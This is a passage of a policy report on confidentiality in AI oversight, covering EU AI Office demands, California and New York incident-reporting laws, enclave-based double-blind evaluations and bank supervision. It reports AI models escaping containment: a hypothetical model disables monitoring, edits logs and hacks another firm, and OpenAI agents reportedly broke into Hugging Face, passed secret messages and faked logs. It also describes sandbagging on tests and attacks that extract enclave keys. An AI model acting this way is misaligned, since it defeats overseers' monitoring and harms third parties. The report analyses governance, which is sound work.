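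A journalist could ask for the transcripts under the EU's regulation on public access to documents, but would almost certainly fail. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It can also refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. The journalist would have a better chance of getting the letter in which the Office asked for the transcripts, perhaps with parts blacked out. After a second refusal, the journalist could go to court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

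### How the developer could object

The easiest way for the developer to object is to raise the matter with the Office itself. The developer can argue that the full transcripts are not strictly necessary, offer a redacted set, or ask for more time. The Office will sometimes have good reason to agree, since its officials may not want to be responsible for instructions for making a virus.

If the Office insists, the developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul the demand, normally within two months, and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. It must first show that the demand is a binding decision. In competition cases, companies generally cannot challenge a "simple request" for information, because they are free not to answer it. Mätzler reports that the Office's August letters were titled "simple request". Euractiv's report that the Commission must send a second request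 before it can fine a company for not answering is consistent with this. But Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a "request", without distinguishing between types, so a court might decide that the letters can be challenged. A demand for access to the model is easier to challenge, because the Commission has to make it in a formal decision.

Suing does not suspend the demand. To suspend it, the developer would need an interim order from the court's president, who grants one only to prevent serious and irreparable harm. In 2013 the president stopped the Commission from publishing parts of a decision about a car-glass cartel while the glassmaker Pilkington argued that those parts were confidential. A developer would find it harder to show comparable harm from giving transcripts to officials who must keep them secret.

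In competition cases, the Commission's hearing officers settle disputes over confidentiality and access to files, and they do not report to the department running the investigation. The July regulation gives them no role in AI cases. If the developer's transcripts ended up in the file of a formal case and the Commission wanted to disclose part of them, the developer would have one week to object. The Commission would then decide the dispute itself and could disclose the material a week after notifying the developer, which leaves just enough time to ask the court for an emergency order. This procedure applies only once the Commission has opened formal proceedings. Before then, the developer can rely only on the general confidentiality duties in Article 78.

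A developer that faces a fine has stronger rights. The Commission must give it preliminary findings and at least 21 days to answer. The developer can then see the documents that the findings mention, with others' secrets removed, and a few named outside lawyers and experts can normally read the rest of the file in full. Neither the developer nor these lawyers and experts can see the Commission's internal documents, where evidence of an official's improper motive is most likely to be. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court can cancel, reduce or increase it.

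After a leak, the developer could sue the EU for damages. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court of Justice ordered compensation for Stanley Adams, who had secretly given the Commission evidence against his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. The Commission passed copies of the evidence to the company, which used them to identify him. The Commission also failed to warn him that he risked prosecution. Switzerland arrested him for economic espionage, and his wife killed herself while he was in custody. The Court held the Commission liable for only half the damage, because Adams had also failed to protect himself. The case remains relevant to the AI Office, which now has its own channel for whistleblowers. It also shows that a judgment can repair little of the harm, and a developer would also have to prove that the leak came from the Office.

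A complaint to the European Ombudsman is a slower and milder option. The European Parliament elects the Ombudsman, who can inspect the Commission's files and criticise it for maladministration, but cannot annul a demand or award damages. An American developer would probably have to complain through a European subsidiary, because complainants must be EU citizens or have a residence or registered office in the EU. A complaint would be more useful against a pattern of careless handling than against a demand with an imminent deadline.

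### An enforcer with other jobs

The Commission polices AI developers, promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates the EU's trade agreements. Virkkunen, who speaks for the Commission on enforcing the Act, is also its executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. According to Uuk, the Office briefed the Act's advisory forum in November on both its enforcement and its "innovation work". The Commission also has a special envoy for industrial AI and has been trying to interest the US government in a global agreement on AI.

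An official could therefore be tempted to go easy on an American developer for the sake of a trade deal, or be hard on one that competes with a European company such as Mistral. A briefing for trade negotiators could draw on the transcripts without anyone outside the Commission knowing. There is no public evidence that any of this has happened. If it did, the developer would have a good argument in court, but could use it only if it found out what had happened.

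An independent agency would reduce the temptation, but it would need new legislation, and EU case law restricts how much discretion the Commission can hand to an agency. The Commission could more easily adopt an internal rule that only named officials may read developers' files, with an outside inspector to check the list.

### Weights, logs and staff

The July regulation gives the Commission a right of access to weights but has few rules on protecting them. An annex sets the minimum font size, margins and maximum length (50 pages) of a developer's written reply, but no comparable provision covers whether weights may leave the developer's servers, who may copy them, or how soon the Commission must tell a developer about a break-in. General rules on the cybersecurity of EU institutions apply, and "adequate and effective" protection should mean much more for weights than for ordinary business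 documents, but a developer has to trust the Commission to interpret those words strictly. The regulation allows, but does not require, testing a model on the developer's own machines, which would avoid much of the problem.

The regulation also lets the Commission tell a developer to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's use of the model, where necessary to protect the evaluation. This keeps the test questions secret, but the developer's log may be the only record outside the Commission of what officials did. Charnock and colleagues list audit trails among the standard protections against misuse by evaluators. With logging off, a developer could not distinguish an official measuring the model's hacking ability from one using it to hack somebody. The Commission has no hacking unit of its own, so such misuse is less likely there than at the NSA, but the regulation doesn't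 require the Commission to keep a log. A sealed log, which neither side could open without a judge's permission, would protect the questions and preserve the evidence.

Staffing makes both problems worse. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. He cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An Office without enough specialists has to rely on outsiders. Many of them may have recently worked for developers, and all of them need access to the secrets.

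### What the public can see

The rules that govern the Office are public, but individual cases are much harder to follow. According to KIberblick, the Commission declined to name the developers it had questioned in August or to discuss which model versions are available in the EU.

A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 creates a structural imbalance against regulatory scrutiny. Its argument is weakened by quoting a clause about not hindering enforcement that does not appear in the enacted article. The enacted text does not stop the Office from questioning developers, and it lists the effective implementation of the Act among the interests that secrecy should protect. The more serious problem is that outsiders cannot check the Office. If it closes a case after a private dialogue, they may not learn whether the developer fixed the danger or the Commission lost interest.

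In an open letter that Uuk summarises, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers tell the Office, because the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The public likewise has to trust what the Office says about itself. The European Parliament can question commissioners, and the EU's Court of Auditors can examine how the Office spends its money, but neither routinely reads its case files. Each year, the Commission could publish how many requests it made and why, how many people saw the answers, and when it deleted them.

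## Incident reports in California and New York

California and New York require developers to report certain failures to a state agency, but neither state tests AI models. Each state's agency then holds accounts of incidents that the public may never hear about. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

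### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. It places extra duties on "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The law defines four kinds:

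- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

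A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

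These thresholds are high. If a thief copies a model's weights but has not yet hurt anyone, the developer does not have to report the theft, even though officials would have the best chance of limiting the damage at that point.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

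Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Keshav Narayan (2026) points out that companies often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The summaries could therefore reveal models that competitors do not know exist.

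### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the changes brought the act into line with California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same four definitions of a critical safety incident as California's law.

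New York's deadline is much shorter than California's. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same in both states. Developers must submit summaries of risk from internal use every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule.

The reports go to DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that has already opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT made its first full-time hire only in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

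DIGIT has more power than Cal OES. To develop or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a statement naming its main owners and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can also add reporting and publication duties by regulation. Developers may be wary of giving these powers to a department whose former head was the defendant in *NRA v. Vullo*, a case about informal pressure on companies.

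### Where federal law could intervene

President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI laws days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, as the National Law Review noted. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself; that takes a court ruling, an act of Congress, or a federal rule that Congress has authorized. Both states were still acting on their laws in November 2026, when New York was registering developers and California was proposing to strengthen SB 53.

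SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. For example, a developer's testing agreement with the National Security Agency might forbid it to disclose anything about a model. If the model then escaped, the developer could argue that the agreement overrides its duty to tell California, and the state might be unable to see the agreement to check that claim. The RAISE Act has no such exception.

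Both states may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of their own. New York would still get a copy of each report, but California might get none.

### How the states must protect reports

The two laws give officials similar duties, but New York's leaves them more discretion. The details for New York come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

| | California | New York |
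|---|---|---|
| Access within the agency | Staff with a "specific need to know", for reports related to internal use | Staff "authorized to know", for the same reports |
| State public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt, including copies sent to other government bodies |
| Who else may get incident reports | Legislature, governor, federal government, "appropriate state agencies" | "Other governmental entities"; DIGIT must consider sending them to the attorney general |
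| Sharing of internal-use summaries | Silent | Same rule as for incident reports |
| Trade secrets and security risks | Officials must "strongly consider" them before sharing | Officials may consider them |
| How recipients may use reports | Silent | Silent |
| How long the state may keep reports | Silent | Silent |
| Annual report | Anonymized, aggregated information, from January 2027 | The same from January 2028, plus anything DIGIT thinks relevant |

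Neither law limits the purposes for which the state may use a report. Neither requires the state to log who reads a report, tell the developer when it shares one, or notify the developer of a break-in. The duty to restrict access covers only reports related to internal use, so access to a report about a model on sale is restricted only if other state rules require it.

Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from documents they publish, such as their safety frameworks, but must describe and justify the redactions where they can and keep the full text for five years. The laws give no equivalent right to redact an incident report. In practice, a developer can still leave out the escape method, because a "short and plain statement" does not have to include it.

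State exemptions also do not apply to everyone who might receive a copy of a report. The federal Freedom of Information Act would govern a report sent to a federal agency, which could probably withhold much of it as confidential business information. Keshav Narayan proposes that New York share reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would warn other states quickly, but each state's own public-records law would apply to the copies it received.

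California protects whistleblowers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If retaliation appears to have played a part in a dismissal, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticized late amendments that narrowed who is eligible. An engineer whose job doesn't include this risk work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

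The final RAISE Act dropped the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so employees in New York depend on the state's general labour law. Neither state's AI law protects an official who discovers that a colleague has misused a report, so that official would have to rely on the ordinary protections for public employees.

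### A model gets past its containment

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model internally to write code. In March 2027 the model disables a monitoring program, edits the logs to hide this, reaches the internet and breaks into another firm's servers. Nobody is injured. The exception for evaluations does not apply because the model was doing ordinary work. The developer concludes that the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, so it has to report the incident.

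In California, the developer files through a confidential portal run by Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The law that governs the center gives seats to several other bodies, including the attorney general's office and the FBI. Their representatives should not see this report automatically, because only staff with a specific need to know may read reports about internal use. But SB 53 lets Cal OES decide who has that need.

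Cal OES may then send the report to any part of the federal government without asking the developer. The Commerce Department could use it to support another export order like the one against Anthropic, and the National Security Agency could study the escape method for its own operations. SB 53 would not prevent either use, and the federal Trade Secrets Act probably would not either.

The state can also use the report against the developer. A July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly's privacy committee described a version of SB 53 that sent incident reports directly to the attorney general, who can sue developers. The legislature later changed the recipient to Cal OES, but Cal OES may forward a report, and no rule stops the attorney general from relying on it. If the report shows that the developer ignored its own safety framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to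 $1 million for each violation.

The maximum penalty for failing to report is also $1 million. A large developer may therefore decide that hiding an embarrassing incident is worth the risk, especially if few employees know about it.

If the developer also operates the model in New York, it must report the incident there within 72 hours. DIGIT must consider giving the report to the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The attorney general has set up an AI unit to enforce state law, investigate harms and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The RAISE Act does not prevent the unit from using an incident report for all three purposes.

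The public might learn nothing about the incident in 2027. California's next annual report would include it only in anonymized form and omit anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Because there are so few frontier developers, even a short description could identify the company, so Cal OES may publish little more than a count. Neither law requires anyone to warn the firm whose servers the model entered.

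### The first year of reporting

An escape by OpenAI's models tested California's law in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters to measure how well they could hack, and the models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

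Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES deputy director, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. No published account describes an injury or damage close to $1 billion, so he was probably right under most parts of the definition.

The clause on deception is harder. KQED wrote that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. Later in August, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research reported on the incident. METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring. Cal OES could still argue that this did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk, but Snow had given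 his answer before the report came out. California's attorney general has announced an investigation.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes, which did not trigger SB 53 either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The public learned of them because the companies chose to publish. OpenAI also chose what outsiders could examine. The outside investigators covered 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards or its response, the subjects a regulator would most need to understand.

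The number of reports Cal OES has received is not public. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The first year therefore provides almost no evidence on whether confidentiality makes developers more candid.

There is better evidence that publication helps outsiders hold developers to account. In February, according to Fortune (2026), a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards required by its own published framework. OpenAI disputed this. The group could make such a specific accusation because SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them. Outsiders cannot check a confidential incident report in the same way.

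### Candour or publication

California's legislature sensibly justified secrecy on the grounds that details in an incident report could endanger the public or hamper officials who are still dealing with the incident. Publicity can also make reports less candid, because a developer that expects its report to appear in the press will have a lawyer remove everything the law does not require.

But developers also have reason to fear the attorney general. The confidentiality rules in both states protect a company from embarrassment but not from penalties based on its own reports. Protection from some penalties may do more to encourage candid reports than protection from the press.

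*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points to older reporting systems in industries such as nuclear power and civil aviation. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports. The aviation regulator may not use these reports to punish the people who filed them, unless they involve accidents or crimes. A separate body investigates accidents and publishes its findings.

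A state could adapt aviation's reporting system for AI. It could keep reports of near misses confidential and bar the attorney general from using a prompt, honest report as evidence for a penalty. For escapes that reached someone else's computers, it could require an immediate private warning to the victim and a public account once the developer had fixed the flaw. Removing names would work less well than in aviation, because there are thousands of pilots and only a few frontier developers.

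A developer could abuse this protection by reporting its own misconduct to make the evidence unusable. The protection should therefore exclude deliberate violations and leave the attorney general free to use evidence from other sources. It should also bind any agency that receives a copy of the report, or developers would still worry about how the federal government might use it.

California is now considering a much stronger law. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent testing, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Wider reporting would fix the main weakness of the first year, when the law's definition of a reportable incident seems to have missed the incidents people were most worried about. The shutdown power could make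 developers less candid, for fear that a frank report would get their newest model taken off the market. The state could reduce that fear by publishing the standard for a shutdown and requiring officials to confirm the danger independently when there is time.

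## Testing a model without taking custody of it

State officials in California and New York can read an incident report without running the model involved. A body that tests models has to run them, which creates a conflict because the developer wants to keep its weights secret and the evaluator wants to keep its test questions secret.

If a developer trains on leaked questions, its model usually looks better than it is. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models as strong evidence that about half had trained on test data. But a developer might prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could train its model to underperform on the particular tasks in a test, or to behave safely only on those tasks.

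### The OpenMined trial

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, worked with staff from AISI and Anthropic to try to protect both secrets at once. They rented an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, from Microsoft's cloud service and used a secure enclave on it to keep data hidden from the machine's operator.

Neither Anthropic nor AISI risked anything valuable in the test. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that it used GPT-2, an old and freely available model, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of AISI's confidential questions.

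The partners agreed on a test, ran it and delivered the result in 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. They spent the rest of the time writing, reviewing and approving the program. They had also planned to measure how long each organisation took to get internal approval, which could easily be longer than the call, but they published no figure. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* concedes that the trial missed the main goal of having two organisations protect their actual secrets.

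### How the method works

OpenMined's software, PySyft, takes the two sides through these steps:

1. Each side supplies a mock version of its secret, such as invented questions in the right format. A researcher at either organisation uses the mock versions to write the test program.
2. Both sides read the program and approve it, and agree who will receive the result.
3. The enclave loads the approved software. As it does so, the chip computes a hash of each layer, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. The chip signs the fingerprints with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into it. This signed statement is an attestation.
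4. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the fingerprints against the software it approved. If anything differs, it sends nothing.
5. Each side encrypts its secret and sends it to the enclave, where only the approved software can decrypt it.
6. The program runs the test and sends the result to the agreed recipients. The enclave then shuts down and erases everything else.

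A fingerprint is useful only if the people checking it know which code produces it. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from its published source and get the same fingerprint. The people checking also send the chip a random number to include in its attestation, so that a dishonest operator can't reuse an old attestation.

The program that runs a model can also contain trade secrets, which an evaluator would see by reading all the code. The 2026 report by Trask and colleagues proposes that a developer black out the sensitive parts. The software then checks that the hidden code calls only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. This could let an evaluator approve the code without reading all of it.

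### One secret test and one score

Suppose AISI has 200 secret questions about pathogens, each with one correct answer, and a developer has an unreleased model. Both approve a program that asks the model every question, counts the correct answers and outputs only the total. They check the attestation and send their encrypted files to the enclave, which runs the program and outputs 131.

AISI now knows that the model got 65.5% of the questions right, but has learned nothing else about the weights. Even if the agreement lets the developer see the score, the developer does not learn what AISI asked or which 69 questions the model got wrong. If one of the developer's engineers had secretly added a line of code to save the questions, the fingerprint would have changed and AISI would not have sent them.

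Restricting the output to one number also limits the damage from a flaw that both sides missed. A total from 0 to 200 has 201 possible values, so it carries less than 8 bits of information. A hidden routine that used the score to leak the model's weights would need more than a billion runs to get one gigabyte out.

The agreement must also limit how many versions of a model the developer may submit. Otherwise, the developer could keep submitting versions until one scored well, even without seeing the questions. Meta tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard before it released Llama 4, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

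A score alone is often not enough for an evaluator, because it doesn't show whether the model failed a question because it didn't know the answer, refused to give it, or formatted it incorrectly. Evaluators usually need the transcripts to find out, which leaves them holding dangerous answers that they could leak.

### Larger models and real secrets

GPT-2's largest version has about 1.5 billion weights, while frontier models can have more than a trillion. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. Storing them would take at least 13 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each, and running the model would take more memory. The 2024 trial did not test a group of enclaves working together, and its organisers warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal details of a model. The trial also did not hide the model's architecture, and it required everyone involved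 to be online at once.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners reported the first such test with real secrets on both sides. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditor, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with questions from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these questions before. Only AVERI could decrypt the model's answers to them, which it graded before giving Google a confidential report. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions, and the partners published no score from either test.

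This trial was much more convincing than the first, but it tested Flash-Lite, which Google had launched as the fastest and cheapest model in its family and which fitted on one H100. Google's engineers could not remove all the proprietary code, so AVERI agreed to a test in which it could not inspect everything or check it all against the approved list. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the operating system. Google's services signed and checked the attestation, and the enclave ran in Google's cloud. An evaluator that distrusted Google would have found these conditions hard to accept.

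The enclave itself slows computation by less than 5%, according to Nvidia's measurements. The 2026 report names legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Reviewing a program that counts answers is fairly easy. A hacking test in which an agent runs commands for hours needs far more software, and each extra tool could introduce a leak. The report also speculates that an enclave could stop a model that altered its own test environment, because the fingerprint would no longer match. But the chip takes fingerprints as software loads, so it would not necessarily detect a later change.

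Despite these limits, CAISI is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers' and data owners' secrets, and expects the research to inform voluntary standards. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) predicts that the method will matter most for tests of hacking ability and tests by governments.

### Attacks on the hardware

An enclave's protection depends on the chip's keys staying secret. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts some of those keys. They built a device for under $1,000, placed it between a server's processor and its memory, and recorded the encrypted traffic. The processor always encrypts the same data at the same address identically, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and work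 out keys from them.

The researchers recovered attestation keys from Intel machines. Anyone with such a key can forge a statement that a machine is running approved software when it is not. They showed that this could also defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Shortly before, a team including researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium had used a device that cost about $50 to break enclaves on servers with older memory.

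These attacks require physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD say their enclaves are not designed to resist such attacks. A remote criminal could not easily carry them out, but the owner of the building could, and in AI testing the owner may well be one of the two parties. If a government hosts the enclave, its intelligence agencies have the skill and opportunity to extract the weights. If the developer hosts it, the evaluator's questions are at risk. The 2026 report by Trask and colleagues states that a cloud provider could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. TEE.fail showed that this claim is too strong. A neutral host with sealed servers and cameras would help, though both sides would then have to trust the host.

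Secrets can also leak outside the enclave. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. The AI marketplace OpenRouter disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. A prompt can leak before it reaches the enclave, so Phala's apparent removal does not prove that the hardware failed.

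### Three other ways to get access

Charnock and colleagues sort access by how much of a model an evaluator can see. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to different words. White-box access covers everything, including the ability to train the model further. A restricted interface can provide some white-box tools, so the level of access does not determine where the model is kept.

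Testing through an interface is the easiest and most common arrangement. Evaluators can learn how the model responds to the prompts they try, and the model's written reasoning can help them tell a refusal from ignorance. The developer keeps the weights, but word probabilities can reveal the model's size and some of its architecture. The evaluator reveals more, because every question reaches the developer's computers in readable form. The developer can promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator can't easily check, and even an honest developer might add them to its training data by accident.

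Visitors working on a developer's premises can examine records that the company would never send out. For their review of the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and drew on about 1,300 transcripts. However, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that the terms agreed with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose during training. Arms inspectors accept similar limits under "managed access", which lets them answer their question without seeing unrelated secrets.

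Apollo Research wants evaluators to review training as well, because a model might start to deceive its developers midway and learn to hide it before the final tests. Apollo experimented with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training and found that behaviour can change a great deal. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version.

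A company can use locked reading rooms, escorts and background checks to stop visitors from taking files, but it can't stop them from remembering what they read. It can also learn about the evaluator's methods by watching which files the visitors open and, if they use its computers, which tests they run.

**Transferring the weights.** An evaluator with its own copy can do almost anything the developer can, including repeating a test exactly a year later. The developer sees none of the questions and cannot cut off access during a test. But the whole model can leak, and the developer cannot monitor what officials do with it. In their 2026 report, Trask and colleagues found no case in which a developer had given an outside evaluator unencrypted frontier weights to keep test questions secret. The security company OPAQUE has proposed a standard that would lock weights to approved hardware, which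 could reduce the risk of theft. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

### The RUSI matrix

Hurel and colleagues compared the security risks of different kinds of access in more detail. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 with 39 experts, including AI engineers, evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier developers.

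Their study covers seven risks. Four are deliberate attacks on the model: theft, reconstruction (learning enough about how a developer built a model to make a similar one), manipulation and jailbreaks. The others are accidental exposure, stolen logins and access that continues after a test ends. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, "medium" means the access helps significantly, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The summary refers to six kinds of access, but the matrix has eight rows.

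| What the evaluator can reach | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Jailbreaks | Theft, stolen logins, continuing access | Reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| The model's internals, read only | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreaks, stolen logins | None |
| The model's internals, with power to change them | Manipulation, jailbreaks, continuing access | Theft, accidental exposure, stolen logins | None |
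| System settings | None | Jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen logins, continuing access | Manipulation |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, stolen logins | Jailbreaks |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreaks, stolen logins | Manipulation |
| Tools and outside connections | Continuing access | Jailbreaks | None |
| Computers that run the model | Stolen logins, continuing access | Theft, manipulation, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreaks |

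The ratings rest partly on expert judgement, and the study calls them only indicative. Even so, every row has at least one medium risk, which is a useful warning against treating limited access as safe. The study recommends enclaves to protect against theft and accidental exposure, along with simpler measures such as logins that expire automatically.

The study leaves out government regulators and law enforcement. Its safeguards assume that a contract or memorandum sets the terms of access, which fits AISI's voluntary arrangements better than the European Commission's power to demand a model. The seven risks do not include an evaluator threatening the developer, because a private evaluator has little to threaten it with.

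### What an enclave can enforce

If the hardware is secure, an enclave can greatly reduce leakage and restrict a model to the agreed test without relying on officials' good behaviour. Suppose a developer has approved a program that scores 200 questions. A military unit could not use that copy of the model to look for weaknesses in a foreign network, because that would require a different program, whose fingerprint would not match the approved one.

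Enclaves could also help with the logging problem in Europe, where the Commission may tell a developer to switch off logs that would reveal the Commission's tests. A signed record of the programs' fingerprints would let a judge establish later which programs officials had run, without showing the developer the test questions.

Once a result leaves the enclave, an official could still pass it to trade negotiators or leak it to a newspaper. Secrecy also makes the result harder to dispute. A developer that thinks the questions were unfair cannot read them, and an evaluator cannot be sure the developer will sell the version it submitted. The two sides could give an independent expert a sealed copy of the questions and a fingerprint of the weights, and the expert would examine both if a dispute arose.

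An enclave does not stop an overseer from pressuring the developer. It runs whatever program both sides approve, and the attestation looks the same whether the developer agreed freely or because an official threatened to delay its launch. An overseer that never receives internal documents or working jailbreaks has less to threaten the developer with. But a developer that can test safely in an enclave loses one of its best reasons for refusing a demand, which is that the test would expose its weights.

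Someone still has to decide who may test which models. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, warn that concentrating access decisions too heavily could lead to abuse of regulatory power. An official who makes those decisions can favour one company or punish another without seeing any secrets.

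## Bank supervisors: secrecy, leaks and informal pressure

A secure enclave can keep a developer's secrets from officials. American bank supervisors, by contrast, read the secrets of the companies they oversee, including loan files, board papers and security reports, and the law is supposed to stop them from leaking or misusing what they learn. They have worked this way since the Civil War, so there is a long record of what goes wrong.

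Three federal agencies do most of the bank supervision in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, which hold about two-thirds of American bank assets. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve supervises other state banks and the companies that own banks.

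### Why banks tell examiners damaging facts

Federal law requires a full examination of most banks every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Examiners ask for documents, read a sample of the loans and question managers. They then write a report that rates the bank from one (best) to five on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The report also lists problems for the bank to fix.

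A poor overall rating raises a bank's insurance premiums, restricts its emergency borrowing from the Federal Reserve and may block a merger, according to *Ensuring Fair Access to Banking* (2025), law professor Julie Andersen Hill's testimony to a Senate subcommittee. The management rating carries the most weight and is the most subjective. It depends partly on how well managers respond to supervisors' recommendations, so a bank with strong finances can still get a poor mark for resisting advice.

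Banks must show examiners their records, and obstructing an examination is a crime. But an examiner can't ask for a memo without knowing it exists, so supervision also depends on candour. Suppose a bank's largest borrower is about to default. If the bank tells its examiner, the two can plan for the loss. If the news gets out, depositors may rush to withdraw their money, and the bank may have to sell its assets so cheaply that it fails even though it was solvent. The OCC (2026) argues that banks would share less, and examiners would criticise less frankly, if either feared disclosure. Congress has also protected candour by letting banks show examiners their lawyers' advice without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else.

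### The agency owns the secret

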